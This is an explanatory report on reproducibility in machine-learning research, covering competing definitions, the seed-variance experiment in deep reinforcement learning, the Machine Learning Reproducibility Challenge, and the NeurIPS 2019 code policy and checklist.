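# Reproducibility as a reason to release machine-learning code and models

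## What reproducibility means in machine learning

A scientific result is reproducible if other people can obtain it too. Reproducibility became a public worry in machine learning in the late 2010s, as researchers who tried to reproduce published results often failed. From 2017, a group of these researchers, several of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that authors should release their code so that others could check their results. Conferences adopted parts of this argument in their procedures, and it later became part of the dispute over whether companies should publish capable AI models.

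### The parts of an experiment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the model on data, measures its error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. Anyone who has the finished weights and the code to run them can use the model without repeating the training.

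Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training begins, such as the size of the network or how far each step moves the weights. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, including the starting weights, so the same program takes a different path through training when the seed changes. A benchmark is a shared task with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare a new method with older ones, called baselines.

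Most experimental papers in machine learning mainly claim that a new method beats the baselines on some benchmark. The artefacts are the code, data, weights and training logs behind that claim, which researchers could release with the paper.

### Two ways to check a result

In a re-run, an outsider repeats the experiment with the authors' code and data. An outsider who lacks the code, or chooses to ignore it, can instead reimplement the method from its written description.

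A re-run tests whether the published materials produce the published number, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. A reimplementation tests whether the method, built from its description, has the claimed effect. Reimplementation takes far more work, and a failure is hard to interpret because the original result may be wrong, the description may omit something important, or the reimplementation may contain a mistake.

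The literature has no settled definition of "reproducibility". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, uses the term when an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artefacts, and "replicability" when the group develops its own, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, similarly call work "reproducible" when it uses the same data and the same analytical tools. They call a reimplementation on the same data "robust" and reserve "replicable" for work on fresh data. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, nearly reverse the terms. They use "replication" for work that uses the original code,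 and "reproducibility" for an independent team recreating the same qualitative results.

| Whose usage | Re-run | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | reproducibility | replicability |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducibility | robustness |
| Raff and Farris | replication | reproducibility |

Two authors can agree on every fact and still appear to disagree about whether released code makes research "reproducible", because they use the word differently. In this report, it covers both re-running the original code and reimplementing the method, and "re-run" and "reimplementation" distinguish the two where the difference matters.

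Real attempts can be hard to classify as either reproduction or replication. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers used other people's original code and data on different machines. In one case, they moved benchmarks written for graphics processors onto ordinary processors, which they considered closer to replication even though they wrote no new version of the method.

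### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

When the thing under study is a large trained model, what outsiders can check depends on what its owner hands over.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the owner's service. They can send it questions and score the answers, but the owner may alter the model in the meantime. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* describes attempts to repeat studies built on commercial language models. These attempts fitted neither of the ACM's definitions, because the models change and the original studies' materials were often incomplete.

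An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Outsiders can test a fixed copy for as long as they like and look inside it. To check an account of how the developer trained it, they also need the data and the training code. A fully open model includes these, and usually intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. An outsider with enough computing power could in principle re-run the whole process. Under structured access, an owner lets chosen outsiders study a model under controlled conditions without publishing the weights.

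### One algorithm, two learning curves

A well-known demonstration that a published comparison can mislead comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more rewards from its environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each training step can change the agent's behaviour. The tests used HalfCheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run.

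*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* describes training an agent ten times with the same code and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. It then splits the runs into two groups of five and plots each group's average reward against the amount of training. The two curves are visibly different. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.0916 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means a gap that large would appear about once in 625 tries if both groups came from the same source, yet both groups did come from the same code and hyperparameters. If one curve had been labelled "our method" and the other "baseline", a reader would have seen a clear improvement that didn't exist.

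The exact p-value deserves little weight. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split would turn up about once in 126 random draws. The effect also did not appear on every benchmark. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, with the same figures for HalfCheetah and a second benchmark, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper, on which the two halves did not differ significantly (p = 0.1825). The experiment shows that averages over five seeds can produce a false difference, but not how often they do.

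This was a problem because five seeds was normal practice. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs behind seven earlier papers: four averaged three or five runs, one used between three and nine, and two reported only their best few. Reporting only the best few runs is worse than using too few. In the conference talk *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Pineau (2018) showed ten runs next to the top three of the ten; the top three seem to beat the baseline and look much less variable. Islam and colleagues point out that several known codebases contain routines that search for the best seed. Of 50 reinforcement-learning papers from 2018 that Pineau surveyed for the talk, 5% applied any significance test.

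Henderson and colleagues found that results varied with the codebase as well as the seed. They ran TRPO from two public codebases with what they describe as the same hyperparameter configuration. On HalfCheetah, the first earned an average reward of 3,576 and the second 1,046. On Hopper, the first earned 2,021 and the second 2,965. If a paper says only that it beat TRPO, readers can't tell which implementation it beat.

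Publishing the code shows which implementation of TRPO a paper used, and Henderson and colleagues ask for codebases to be packaged with publications, together with all hyperparameters and details of the experimental setup. But an outsider who re-runs that code with the same five seeds should get the same flattering curve, which doesn't test the paper's claim. More runs with new seeds would expose the error, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a paper on how to choose the number of runs, also recommends them. Having the code makes those extra runs much easier, but someone still has to do them.

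### The verification argument

One of the senior researchers on the Henderson paper was Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University who also ran Facebook's AI research lab in Montreal. She became the public face of the campaign for reproducibility. In *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* (Meta AI, 2019), she traces her interest to a group of her McGill students who tried to improve on another lab's reinforcement-learning model and could not get it to work. After reading the papers and the code and writing to the authors, the students learned that they needed some "creative manipulations" to come near the published results.

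In 2017, when she was having students at several universities reproduce conference papers, she drew a distinction in Quartz that much of the later debate relies on. She said that people who build systems no one else can build are "producing a scientific artifact", which can advance knowledge, but "it's a different standard than producing a scientific result". (By "artifact" she meant the system itself, whereas elsewhere in this report the word means the code and data behind it.) She meant that even an impressive demonstration has not yet met the test that makes a finding part of science.

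Put in steps, the case for release runs as follows:

1. A result counts as scientific knowledge only when people other than its authors can check it.
2. To check a machine-learning result, those people need the artefacts behind it.
3. So the authors should release the artefacts.

The verification argument for releasing code and models is that a finding must be reproducible to be believed, and that others need the code and models to reproduce it. The first claim has wide support. Babatunde Olorisade, then a doctoral student at Keele University, told Quartz that "verifiable knowledge is the foundation of science", and in her 2018 talk Pineau quoted a report for the US National Science Foundation that calls reproducibility a "minimum necessary condition" for believing a finding. In support of the second claim, Olorisade compared the software, its configuration and the data in a computer experiment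 to gravity and temperature in a physical one, because nobody can repeat an experiment without knowing its conditions.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step and the move from there to the conclusion. The artefact may not be needed, because a competent group can rebuild a method from a good enough written description. Raff and Farris think this is the better test. Without code, a method spreads only as others succeed in rebuilding it, so its spread is evidence that it works, and authors whose method nobody can rebuild come under pressure to explain it properly. Their main example is word2vec, an influential technique for turning words into lists of numbers. Its creators released code that became widely used, but it took six years for anyone to publicly document that the code and the paper do not perform the same steps. Raff and Farris suspect that the field would have been better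 off in the long run without the release.

They label their paper an opinion piece and admit that they have no evidence of the same quality for this part of it. The word2vec example also supports releasing code, because the mismatch could be found only by comparing the program with the paper. Without the program, people would have failed to rebuild word2vec and had little idea why.

Having the code may also not be enough. Pineau and colleagues concede that code can contain mistakes, which a re-run will repeat, and that reimplementing from the paper has "significant value". They answer that code still helps a great deal with both verifying a method and rebuilding it, just as it is far easier to check a proof of Fermat's last theorem than to find one. Some knowledge is missing from both the paper and the code. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, is simple enough that many people have rebuilt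 it, yet Raff and Farris note that neither source explains where its default settings came from, and later work found better ones. Code is also of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. Pineau and colleagues reply that others reproduced both AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and BERT, a Google language model, within months of their release. This shows that cost did not stop everybody, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary researchers, who had no such budget.

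Finally, a person can accept the first two steps of the argument and still think that, in a given case, the drawbacks of release outweigh the benefits. Medical and financial data can expose the people they describe, and companies have trade secrets in their software. Pineau never claimed that the argument overrides these concerns. "No one is demanding that a company release all its proprietary code and data", she wrote for Meta AI, and she suggested substitutes such as artificially generated data, or partial code that others can read but not run. Publishing the weights of a capable model carries a further risk, since anyone can misuse them and the developer cannot take them back.

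### Facebook's policy of open research

Pineau's employer, Facebook, was already releasing a good deal of its research. It announced its AI laboratory in December 2013, with Yann LeCun of New York University due to become its head the next month, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). When the lab, named Facebook AI Research (FAIR), opened a Paris branch, Facebook (2015) said that its "open model" spurred innovation, encouraged "collaboration and mutual review", and helped everyone move faster. In a review of FAIR's first five years, Facebook said the lab published early and often and open-sourced research code, data sets and tools "where possible". These tools included PyTorch, a library for building neural networks that researchers in many other organisations adopted.

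Letting others check results was only one of several reasons for openness. LeCun told The Next Web (2020) that Facebook was open because it lacked the science and technology for the things it wanted to build, and so needed the whole research community to advance. Pineau, who later ran all of FAIR and left the company in May 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025), came closer to the verification argument in an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research*. She said that researchers hold themselves to a higher standard when they know the world will scrutinise their data, algorithms and evaluations. But she also said that openness helped FAIR recruit and keep good people, and that Meta, as Facebook was by then called, gave up little by it, because the strength of its products came from the number of people using them and not from "a secret sauce about AI".

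Those last reasons, unlike the verification argument, depend on the company's circumstances. They would weaken if a model became the product, or if rivals gained more than Meta did from what it published, but outsiders would have just as much need to check the results. The words "where possible" also let Facebook judge, project by project, what it could release.

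## The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, 2018–2026

Released code makes a result easier to check, but checking it still takes weeks, and researchers earn little credit for it. In 2017 Pineau and three colleagues turned to graduate students who needed a final project for a machine-learning course. Each team would choose a recent paper, try to reproduce its results and publish a report on the attempt. The program began as the ICLR Reproducibility Challenge and continues as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

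ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the field's main conferences. It suited the challenge's organisers because its submissions appear on OpenReview, a public peer-review website, while they are still under review. Outsiders could read a paper, question its authors and post their findings before the conference decided whether to accept it. The dates also fitted the autumn teaching term.

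### How a team reproduces a paper

The organisers set out the original rules in McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* and asked participants to think of themselves as inspectors. Registration opened on 28 October 2017, and teams that wanted the conference to consider their reports had about seven weeks, until 15 December, to submit them.

A team starts by claiming a paper. In the second edition, according to McGill University's *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge*, the team filled in a form, and the organisers' system opened a public GitHub thread for the claim. Other teams could search these threads to avoid papers already claimed. A team that gave up could close its thread and free the paper for others.

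The team then gathers whatever the authors have released and decides which results to test. The organisers told participants to use the authors' code if it existed, and encouraged authors to release their code for this purpose. The organisers also allowed reimplementation, which they called a higher bar.

Teams did not have to reproduce a whole paper. A team without enough computing power for the new method could test only the baselines, such as a simple statistical model that runs on a laptop. This could still show that a paper had overstated its improvement. For example, a paper might report 85% accuracy for its new method and 80% for the baseline. If a team tuned the baseline carefully and got 84%, most of the claimed improvement would disappear. The organisers warned that researchers sometimes implement baselines badly or spend less effort choosing the baselines' hyperparameters.

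Teams usually have questions that they can't answer from the paper or the code, so the organisers encouraged them to write to the authors, through OpenReview or privately. The 2018 rules proposed that a participant who contributed significantly to the final paper could become a co-author if the original authors asked for it. In *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019*, an editorial on the second edition, Pineau, Sinha and colleagues (2019) wrote that the first had helped several authors improve their papers. Packt Hub reported, in a summary of Pineau's 2018 talk, that 80% of authors changed their paper after feedback from participants. That figure is second-hand, so the organisers' "several" is the safer claim.

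Finally, the team writes a report describing the questions it tested, its methods and implementation, and its conclusions about the paper. In the first edition, teams posted their reports on OpenReview as reviews of the paper. In later editions, reviewers assessed the reports and chose some for publication.

The third edition, in autumn 2019, moved to NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), another leading conference, and switched to checking papers that the conference had already accepted. Pineau and colleagues explain that it opened on 31 October, just after the deadline for final versions, so that teams could use the code that most authors had submitted by then. The authors' names were also public, which made it easier to work with them. However, a report could no longer influence whether the conference accepted the paper.

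### How many people took part

| Edition | Papers claimed | Institutions | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |
| 2021 | not available | not available | 102 |
| 2022 | not available | not available | 74 |

The first three rows come from Pineau and colleagues. The last two come from Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues' (2023) editorial on the 2022 edition, in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, and show the number of reports that teams submitted. By then teams could choose papers from many conferences and journals.

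The Challenge has always covered a small part of the field. NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019, so the 173 claimed that year were at most 12% of them. The share may be lower because several teams could claim the same paper. Pineau reported in slides that the most popular paper, on deleting people's data from trained models, attracted five claims.

Many teams also claimed a paper to reproduce but never submitted a report. In the 2019 ICLR edition, 90 teams from 31 universities and four companies signed up, but only 26 teams, all from universities, submitted one. At NeurIPS that year, organisers reviewed 84 reports for 173 claims. Teams may have dropped out because they ran out of time or money, lost interest when their course ended, or couldn't get the method working and weren't sure whose fault that was. If that last reason was common, the published reports make machine learning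 look more reproducible than it is.

### Inside the published reports

Four of the 26 reports from the 2019 ICLR edition appeared in a special issue of ReScience C, an open journal for reproductions of computational research. One tested *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* and is a good example of what a reproduction can find even when nothing is wrong with the code.

The paper is about few-shot learning, in which a model must recognise new categories from a handful of examples. The model learns to do this by practising on many small tasks. In each one, it sees a few labelled pictures from each of several classes and must sort new pictures into those classes. In most neural networks, every layer learns through repeated small corrections. The paper's method instead calculates the last layer for each task directly with a formula, which makes it "closed-form". The calculation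 is also "differentiable", meaning the training process can work out how changes to the rest of the network would affect the result, so the whole model can still learn.

This method has to be compared fairly with its rivals before anyone can claim it works better. The reproducing team looked at the number of classes in each practice task, a setting that is easy to miss. Tasks with more classes are harder, and a model trained on them may do better on the test for that reason alone. If the new method was trained with more classes per task than the older methods, some of its advantage could come from the practice tasks rather than the formula. The competing methods have to be trained with the same number of classes to separate the two effects.

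Pineau and colleagues praised the team's discussion of how the number of classes affected reproducibility and fair comparison with earlier work, but did not present it as a refutation. Re-running the original code would have repeated the same choice and produced the same result, so the issue only comes up when somebody compares the experimental setup with those of earlier papers. Released code helps because it records how many classes the experiment used, but the person checking has to know that this number matters.

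Of the other three teams, one extended the released code for *Variational Sparse Coding* and confirmed the hyperparameters with the paper's authors on OpenReview. Another, reproducing *H-detach*, wrote its own version to speed up training. The third tested a method for solving differential equations with neural networks, and published documented code and notebooks that let others repeat its experiments quickly. These reports therefore contain both re-runs and new implementations, sometimes within one project.

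### Why the organisers give no verdict

Since the first edition, the organisers have declined to label papers as reproducible or not. In that edition, they asked participants to report which parts of a paper they could reproduce, and what computing, time, people and correspondence with the authors this required, rather than give a simple pass or fail.

It is hard to give a reproduction a single score, partly because a paper usually makes several claims. For example, a paper might report gains on two benchmarks and credit them to one component of its method. A team trying to reproduce it might match the first gain to within a percentage point, be unable to afford to run the second benchmark, and find that the method works just as well without the component. Someone who wants to use the method would call this a success, while someone who wants to understand it would call it a failure. A single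 score would have to weight each claim, and different readers would reasonably choose different weights.

The effort needed to reproduce a result is also informative. If a team needs two days to reproduce one result and two months plus a dozen emails to reproduce another, recording "yes" for both leaves out most of what the team learned. Pineau and colleagues wrote after the NeurIPS 2019 edition that a reproducibility study rarely has a concise outcome, and that they had not found a score useful as a summary.

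ReScience C puts a coarse mark on each report. Titles begin with "Re", or with "¬Re" (the logician's sign for "not") when the team could not reproduce the work. Reports on the same paper sometimes have different marks. In the 2022 edition, two teams tested *G-Mixup*, a way of creating extra training data for programs that classify networks of linked items, and one report was positive and the other negative. Two reports on *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* split in the same way. In the 2021 edition, three teams tested *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, and two reports were positive and one negative.

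These disagreements needn't mean that one of the teams made a mistake, since teams may test different claims, use different amounts of computing power, or set different standards for how closely results must match. But anyone who had read only one of the G-Mixup reports would have come away with a simple answer that the other contradicts. This is a strong point in the organisers' favour, and also a reason to let several teams work on one paper, which the organisers discouraged in 2019 and explicitly allowed by 2022.

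Because the Challenge does not give verdicts on papers, its hundreds of reports do not show what proportion of machine-learning papers hold up. The marks in ReScience C don't help much. Only three of the 45 reports published from the 2022 edition have the negative mark, but teams chose their own papers, some abandoned their attempts, and reviewers selected among the finished reports. Any of these could explain the low failure rate as easily as sound research could.

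### From a course project to a conference track

Students will reproduce papers for a grade, but professional researchers need publications. Reviewers in machine learning usually reward novelty, and a reproduction typically neither proposes a new method nor improves on the best existing results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers' account of the Challenge's history, describes a series of attempts to make reproductions worth a researcher's time.

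The first step was publication in ReScience C, a journal that publishes reports with their code and reviews. The four reports of 2019 were followed by those from the NeurIPS edition, which Rougier, the journal's editor-in-chief, announced in May 2020 in *Publication of the NeurIPS2019 Reproducibility Challenge reports*. For the 2022 edition, the journal published 45 of the 74 reports submitted. Sinha and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance rate mostly to better reports and methods. Kaggle, a company that runs data-science competitions, also offered $500,000 in cloud-computing credits as prizes for outstanding reports and reviewers.

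In 2023 the organisers moved the challenge to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal with open, year-round review. It has more standing in machine learning than a journal devoted to reproductions, because researchers also publish their original work there. Reproduction papers also began to appear in poster sessions at NeurIPS, alongside the conference's own papers.

The Challenge held its first in-person conference on 21 August 2025 at Princeton University. Sinha (2024), in *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* invited papers on whether published findings generalise, on methods for reproducibility research, and on the state of reproducibility across whole subfields. The organisers considered only papers that TMLR had already accepted. The programme in ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025* included a talk by Soumith Chintala, a founder of PyTorch, titled "Reproducibility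 Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited". Pineau, by then at the AI company Cohere, was senior programme chair, and several of the other organisers still worked at Meta.

NeurIPS has made the Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference, which takes place in Sydney from 6 to 13 December. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must concern work published in leading machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. Confirmations, partial reproductions and failures are welcome.

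The rules for entry are:

- **Review.** TMLR must accept the paper, either as it stands or with minor revisions, and certify it as a reproducibility study. The Challenge's committee then checks that the paper suits the track and decides whether it gets a talk or a poster.
- **Ways in.** Authors can register their interest while TMLR is still reviewing the paper, or nominate it after acceptance. TMLR's area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, can also nominate papers.
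- **Dates.** The window runs from 20 June 2025 to 30 September 2026. The call requires TMLR to have accepted the paper within it, whereas the announcement requires authors to have submitted it within the same dates.
- **Publication.** Accepted papers appear in TMLR and not in the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors may not present the same paper in another NeurIPS track.
- **Code.** NeurIPS strongly recommends that authors share their code and store it in the Software Heritage archive, which gives it a permanent identifier, but it does not require them to.

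It is a little surprising that the rules let a team enter a reproduction without releasing its own code, since the people who began the Challenge thought authors should release theirs. If two such teams disagree about a paper, readers may have no easy way to find out why. NeurIPS planned to notify authors on 7 October 2026, and no list of accepted papers appears to have been public by that date.

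### What students can afford to check

Most participants have been students. Pineau and colleagues found that participation was highest where a professor had made the Challenge a final project, and Sinha and colleagues say that most 2022 participants took part for a course. For the first edition, McGill University asked students to work in groups of three and to expect about twice the work of the term's first project (*Project4 instructions*).

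Course deadlines get reports finished but limit what they can establish. A team with a few weeks has little time to find out why its numbers differ from the paper's, and students are still learning how to rule out their own mistakes. A negative report from such a team is a reason to look harder at the paper, but only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. A positive report is easier to trust because a beginner is unlikely to match a paper's results by accident, although a re-run can match them by repeating the authors' errors.

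Courses also influence which papers teams choose. The University of Amsterdam built a course on fairness and transparency in AI around the Challenge, and roughly half of the 45 reports from the 2022 edition concern fairness, bias or ways of explaining a model's decisions. Four teams published reports on *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, and three on *CrossWalk*. In total, 15 of the 45 reports cover six papers. This overlap is useful for comparing teams but leaves much of the field unexamined. Papers with tidy public code are probably also over-represented, because they make safer course projects, though the organisers published no figures on this.

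A project that assigned papers would avoid some of these distortions. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helped organise an attempt to reproduce the main claims of every paper at another conference, ICML. AI agents did the work, with Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* as their guide.

Money is the other constraint. In the first edition each student received about $50 of credit for Google's cloud computers, and instructors could ask for up to $1,000 per student. Students had to request access to graphics processors, the chips that make training large networks practical. In 2021 a sponsor offered ten $500 grants, each for one paper, according to Weights & Biases' *ML Reproducibility Challenge Spring 2021*. Kaggle's much larger prizes in 2022 went to finished reports, so they could not pay for expensive reproductions in advance.

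Budgets of this size limit which claims get tested. In the 2022 edition, one team reproduced "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners", a paper on models that learn about images by filling in hidden parts of them. The team titled its report "Masked Autoencoders Are Small Scale Vision Learners: A Reproduction Under Resource Constraints". A small experiment can show that the basic method works, but students can't afford to check the claim that it keeps working as models grow.

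Large language models make this problem worse, since nobody can train one on a few hundred dollars of credit. Some students instead study models that other people have trained. In July, TMLR (2025) gave its reproducibility certification to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, on how language models handle competing information, such as a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. In August, it certified a reproduction of *Cooperate or Collapse*, a study of whether groups of AI agents built on language models can cooperate.

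Researchers could run the cooperation study on a closed model, but they need a model's weights to trace which parts of it produce an answer. Neither kind of study checks how the developer trained the model. Checking that would take far more computing power than any edition of the Challenge has offered.

The move to TMLR has at least widened the range of people doing this work. In May 2026 TMLR (2026) gave the same certification to a paper on what makes AI systems good at planning physical actions. Yann LeCun, the first head of Facebook's AI laboratory, co-wrote the paper.

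## The NeurIPS 2019 code policy and checklist

The Challenge relied on volunteers, who could check only a small share of papers. In 2019 NeurIPS also tried to change what every author submitted. Its programme chairs, the researchers who oversee paper selection, drafted a policy on releasing code, and the conference's board approved it before the May submission deadline. NeurIPS also required authors to complete a checklist about their methods. Pineau and colleagues describe both measures in their report on that year's conference.

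### What the policy expected of authors

NeurIPS introduced the policy as an experiment. It applied only to papers that reported experiments with a new or modified algorithm, so it excluded purely mathematical studies of algorithms. It would also exclude a paper that re-tested ten published methods and found no progress among them, although that paper's readers would have just as much reason to want the code.

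Code was "expected but not enforced" for papers the policy covered. Authors who withheld it faced no penalty, and NeurIPS said only that it intended to count the covered papers it accepted without code.

NeurIPS asked for code only for accepted papers, by 27 October 2019, when the final, camera-ready version was due. Authors could attach code to their first submission, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to use it when judging whether the work was sound. The policy therefore did little to keep unsound papers out of the conference, though it could help readers find the problems afterwards.

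NeurIPS asked for the equivalent of an official implementation of the paper's contribution, so authors could submit a new implementation instead of the code they had run. This helps researchers whose original code depends on a company's internal systems, but it makes published results harder to verify. If a paper reports 85% accuracy and the rewritten program reaches 82%, the gap may come from a bug in the original, a step the authors forgot to carry over, or an unlucky seed. Outsiders can still use the method, but without the original code they can't re-run the paper's experiment and will struggle to tell what caused the gap.

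NeurIPS also accepted code that would not run as supplied because it depended on something the authors could not release. The policy's examples were private data, hardware that few people have (such as specialised chips or robots), and libraries that are not open or not free, such as the mathematical software MATLAB. Authors had to explain what they had left out and why, and NeurIPS still expected the code for the algorithm itself. A private library did not qualify for the exemption if it contained the algorithm that the paper claimed as its contribution.

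ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar policy the same year. It told authors that submitting code was completely optional and that it expected to accept credible, high-quality papers without it (ICML, 2019). But ICML also said that the availability of code would count in its decisions, according to the policy text quoted by Pineau and colleagues, so authors had some reason to feel pressure to submit it.

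A 2019 blog post, *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*, defended this middle course. It argued that optional code only adds to what reviewers can see, and that some authors being unable to share code is a poor reason to stop others from doing so. The first claim is the weak one, because if reviewers come to trust papers with code more, authors who can't share any are worse off than before, even though the rules for them haven't changed.

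### Four objections and the organisers' replies

Pineau and colleagues list the four objections they heard most often to having a code policy at all.

One concern was that some data must stay confidential, for example in healthcare or finance. They suggested that authors with such data add results on a public benchmark. Outsiders can then check how the method performs on the benchmark, but they still can't check the claim about the private data. For example, a method for predicting relapses might do well on one hospital's records but no better than the baselines on a public data set, and the public result wouldn't show whether the hospital result was correct.

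Industry researchers worried about proprietary software because their code contained intellectual property or was built on private libraries. The organisers found that, by the final deadline, industry authors reported having submitted code for most of their papers, and that industry papers had a higher acceptance rate than university papers. The policy evidently did not shut companies out. The figures are less informative about companies that withheld code, since that code may have had the most commercial value.

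Another objection was that an experiment may need so many machines that no reviewer, and hardly any researcher, could repeat it even with the code and data. The organisers replied that others had reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months, but that does not help researchers with ordinary budgets. A better answer would be that code is useful even to people who never run it, since they can look up a hyperparameter or notice that the program and the paper describe different steps.

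The last objection was that outsiders who use the authors' code will copy the authors' mistakes. The organisers agreed but still thought the code worth having. According to the instructions for the NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge, reimplementing a method may help to detect anomalies in the authors' code. Reimplementation works best when the original code is also available, because researchers who get a different number can check that code to find out why. So the risk of copying mistakes is a good reason to do more than re-run the code, but it does little to justify withholding it.

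### The checklist, item by item

The organisers proposed the checklist at NeurIPS in late 2018, in response to gaps they kept finding in papers' experimental methods. They drew heavily on the journal Nature's reporting checklist for the life sciences. They tried version 1.1 on the final versions of the 2018 papers, made small changes and issued version 1.2 on 27 March 2019. All authors had to complete it at submission in May, and those with accepted papers did so again with the final version in October. For each item they chose "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and could add a comment.

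Version 1.2 has 17 items in three groups. For models and algorithms, authors state whether they have included:

- a clear description of the mathematical setting, the algorithm or the model
- an analysis of its complexity, meaning how much time, memory and data it needs
- a link to downloadable source code, with a list of all the other software it depends on

For theoretical claims, the checklist items are a statement of the result, a clear explanation of the assumptions, and a complete proof. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, so these items require nothing beyond the paper.

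The remaining eleven items concern experiments. Four are about data: how the authors collected it and how much they had, where others can download it (or the simulated environment), what they excluded or processed beforehand, and how they split it. Researchers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set for the final evaluation. A model trained on test data will look better than it is.

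One checklist item asks for the range of hyperparameters the authors considered, how they chose the best ones, and the values they used. The range matters because it shows how much tuning they did. If they tested 200 settings for their own method and five for the baseline, the final values alone would not show that the comparison was unfair.

Three more items cover the exact number of evaluation runs, how the authors ran the experiments, and the computers they used. The last three are about statistics. Authors should define the measure they report, explain what their error bars mean, and give the spread of the results along with the average.

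These items address the problem in the HalfCheetah experiment, in which two groups of five runs of the same program seemed to differ. An author who met them all would have told readers that each curve averaged five runs and how widely those runs varied. The checklist sets no minimum number of runs, so a reviewer still has to decide whether five are enough.

Only two of the 17 checklist items, the links to code and to data, involve releasing anything. An author with confidential data and proprietary software could have answered "yes" to nearly all the others. The checklist mostly helps readers judge or rebuild a method from its description, while the code policy helps people who want to work with the program.

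### What authors and reviewers reported

More authors released code in 2019 than the year before. Pineau and colleagues compare three conferences:

| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Papers with code at the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | authors may attach it | not available | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | highly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | expected, not enforced | 40% | 74.4% |

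"Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research" concludes that a voluntary policy is sufficient for now, and that 100% code release is not necessarily desirable because some authors have good reasons to withhold code. The rise in code release is large, but it can't be attributed to the policy with much confidence. ICML reached 67% in the same year with a softer request, so authors may have been moving towards release anyway, and the NeurIPS checklist also reminded them about code.

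The NeurIPS 2019 figures also rest on authors' own answers to the checklist. About 40% of submissions claimed to include code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those, or about 29% of all submissions. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, and some authors may have ticked "yes" for a file they meant to add later. There was no similar check on the 74.4% figure, and nobody tested whether the released programs worked.

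Reviewers sometimes used the code they received, even though the policy did not ask them to. In a survey at the end of the review period, reviewers reported 5,298 times that code was available. They had looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (about 43%), and it had helped guide the review in 1,315 (about 25%). When there was no code, they said 3,881 times that they wished there had been.

In the checklist answers, 87% of submissions said they clearly defined the measures or statistics they reported, but, surprisingly, 36% called error bars not applicable to their results. Theory papers can't account for this, since they made up only 9% of submissions. Since 89% of submissions said they described how they ran their experiments, at least a quarter of all submissions both reported experiments and called error bars not applicable. Some of these authors may have had a defensible reason, such as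 a single training run too expensive to repeat. But error bars usually show how much results vary from run to run, and the results of expensive runs also vary.

Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission, which the organisers list among their encouraging signs. The other 66% includes reviewers who had not read the answers, so the share who read them and did not find them useful is smaller. Still, only a minority of reviewers reported any benefit from a form that every author had to complete.

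### Why the link with acceptance proves little

Papers whose authors answered "yes" to checklist items were often more likely to be accepted, and papers with code at submission received higher reviewer scores (p < 0.00000001). These associations do not show that sharing code gets a paper accepted.

A tiny p-value makes coincidence unlikely, but something else could produce both the code and the high score. For example, a group that finishes its experiments a month early has time to tidy its code, run more baselines and rewrite the introduction. Its papers would score well even if no reviewer opened the code. Pineau and colleagues mention a paper's topic and reviewers' expectations as other possible explanations, and say it is too early to rule them out.

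Reviewers who found the checklist answers useful gave higher scores. The organisers take this as a sign that the checklist helps, but a reviewer who already likes a paper may be more inclined to call everything attached to it useful.

The organisers could have tested whether the checklist answers affected acceptance by showing them to a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two halves. In an earlier randomised test of its reviewing, in 2014, NeurIPS sent 10% of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and one group rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Acceptance is therefore a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Even a proven effect on acceptance would not show that the work had improved.

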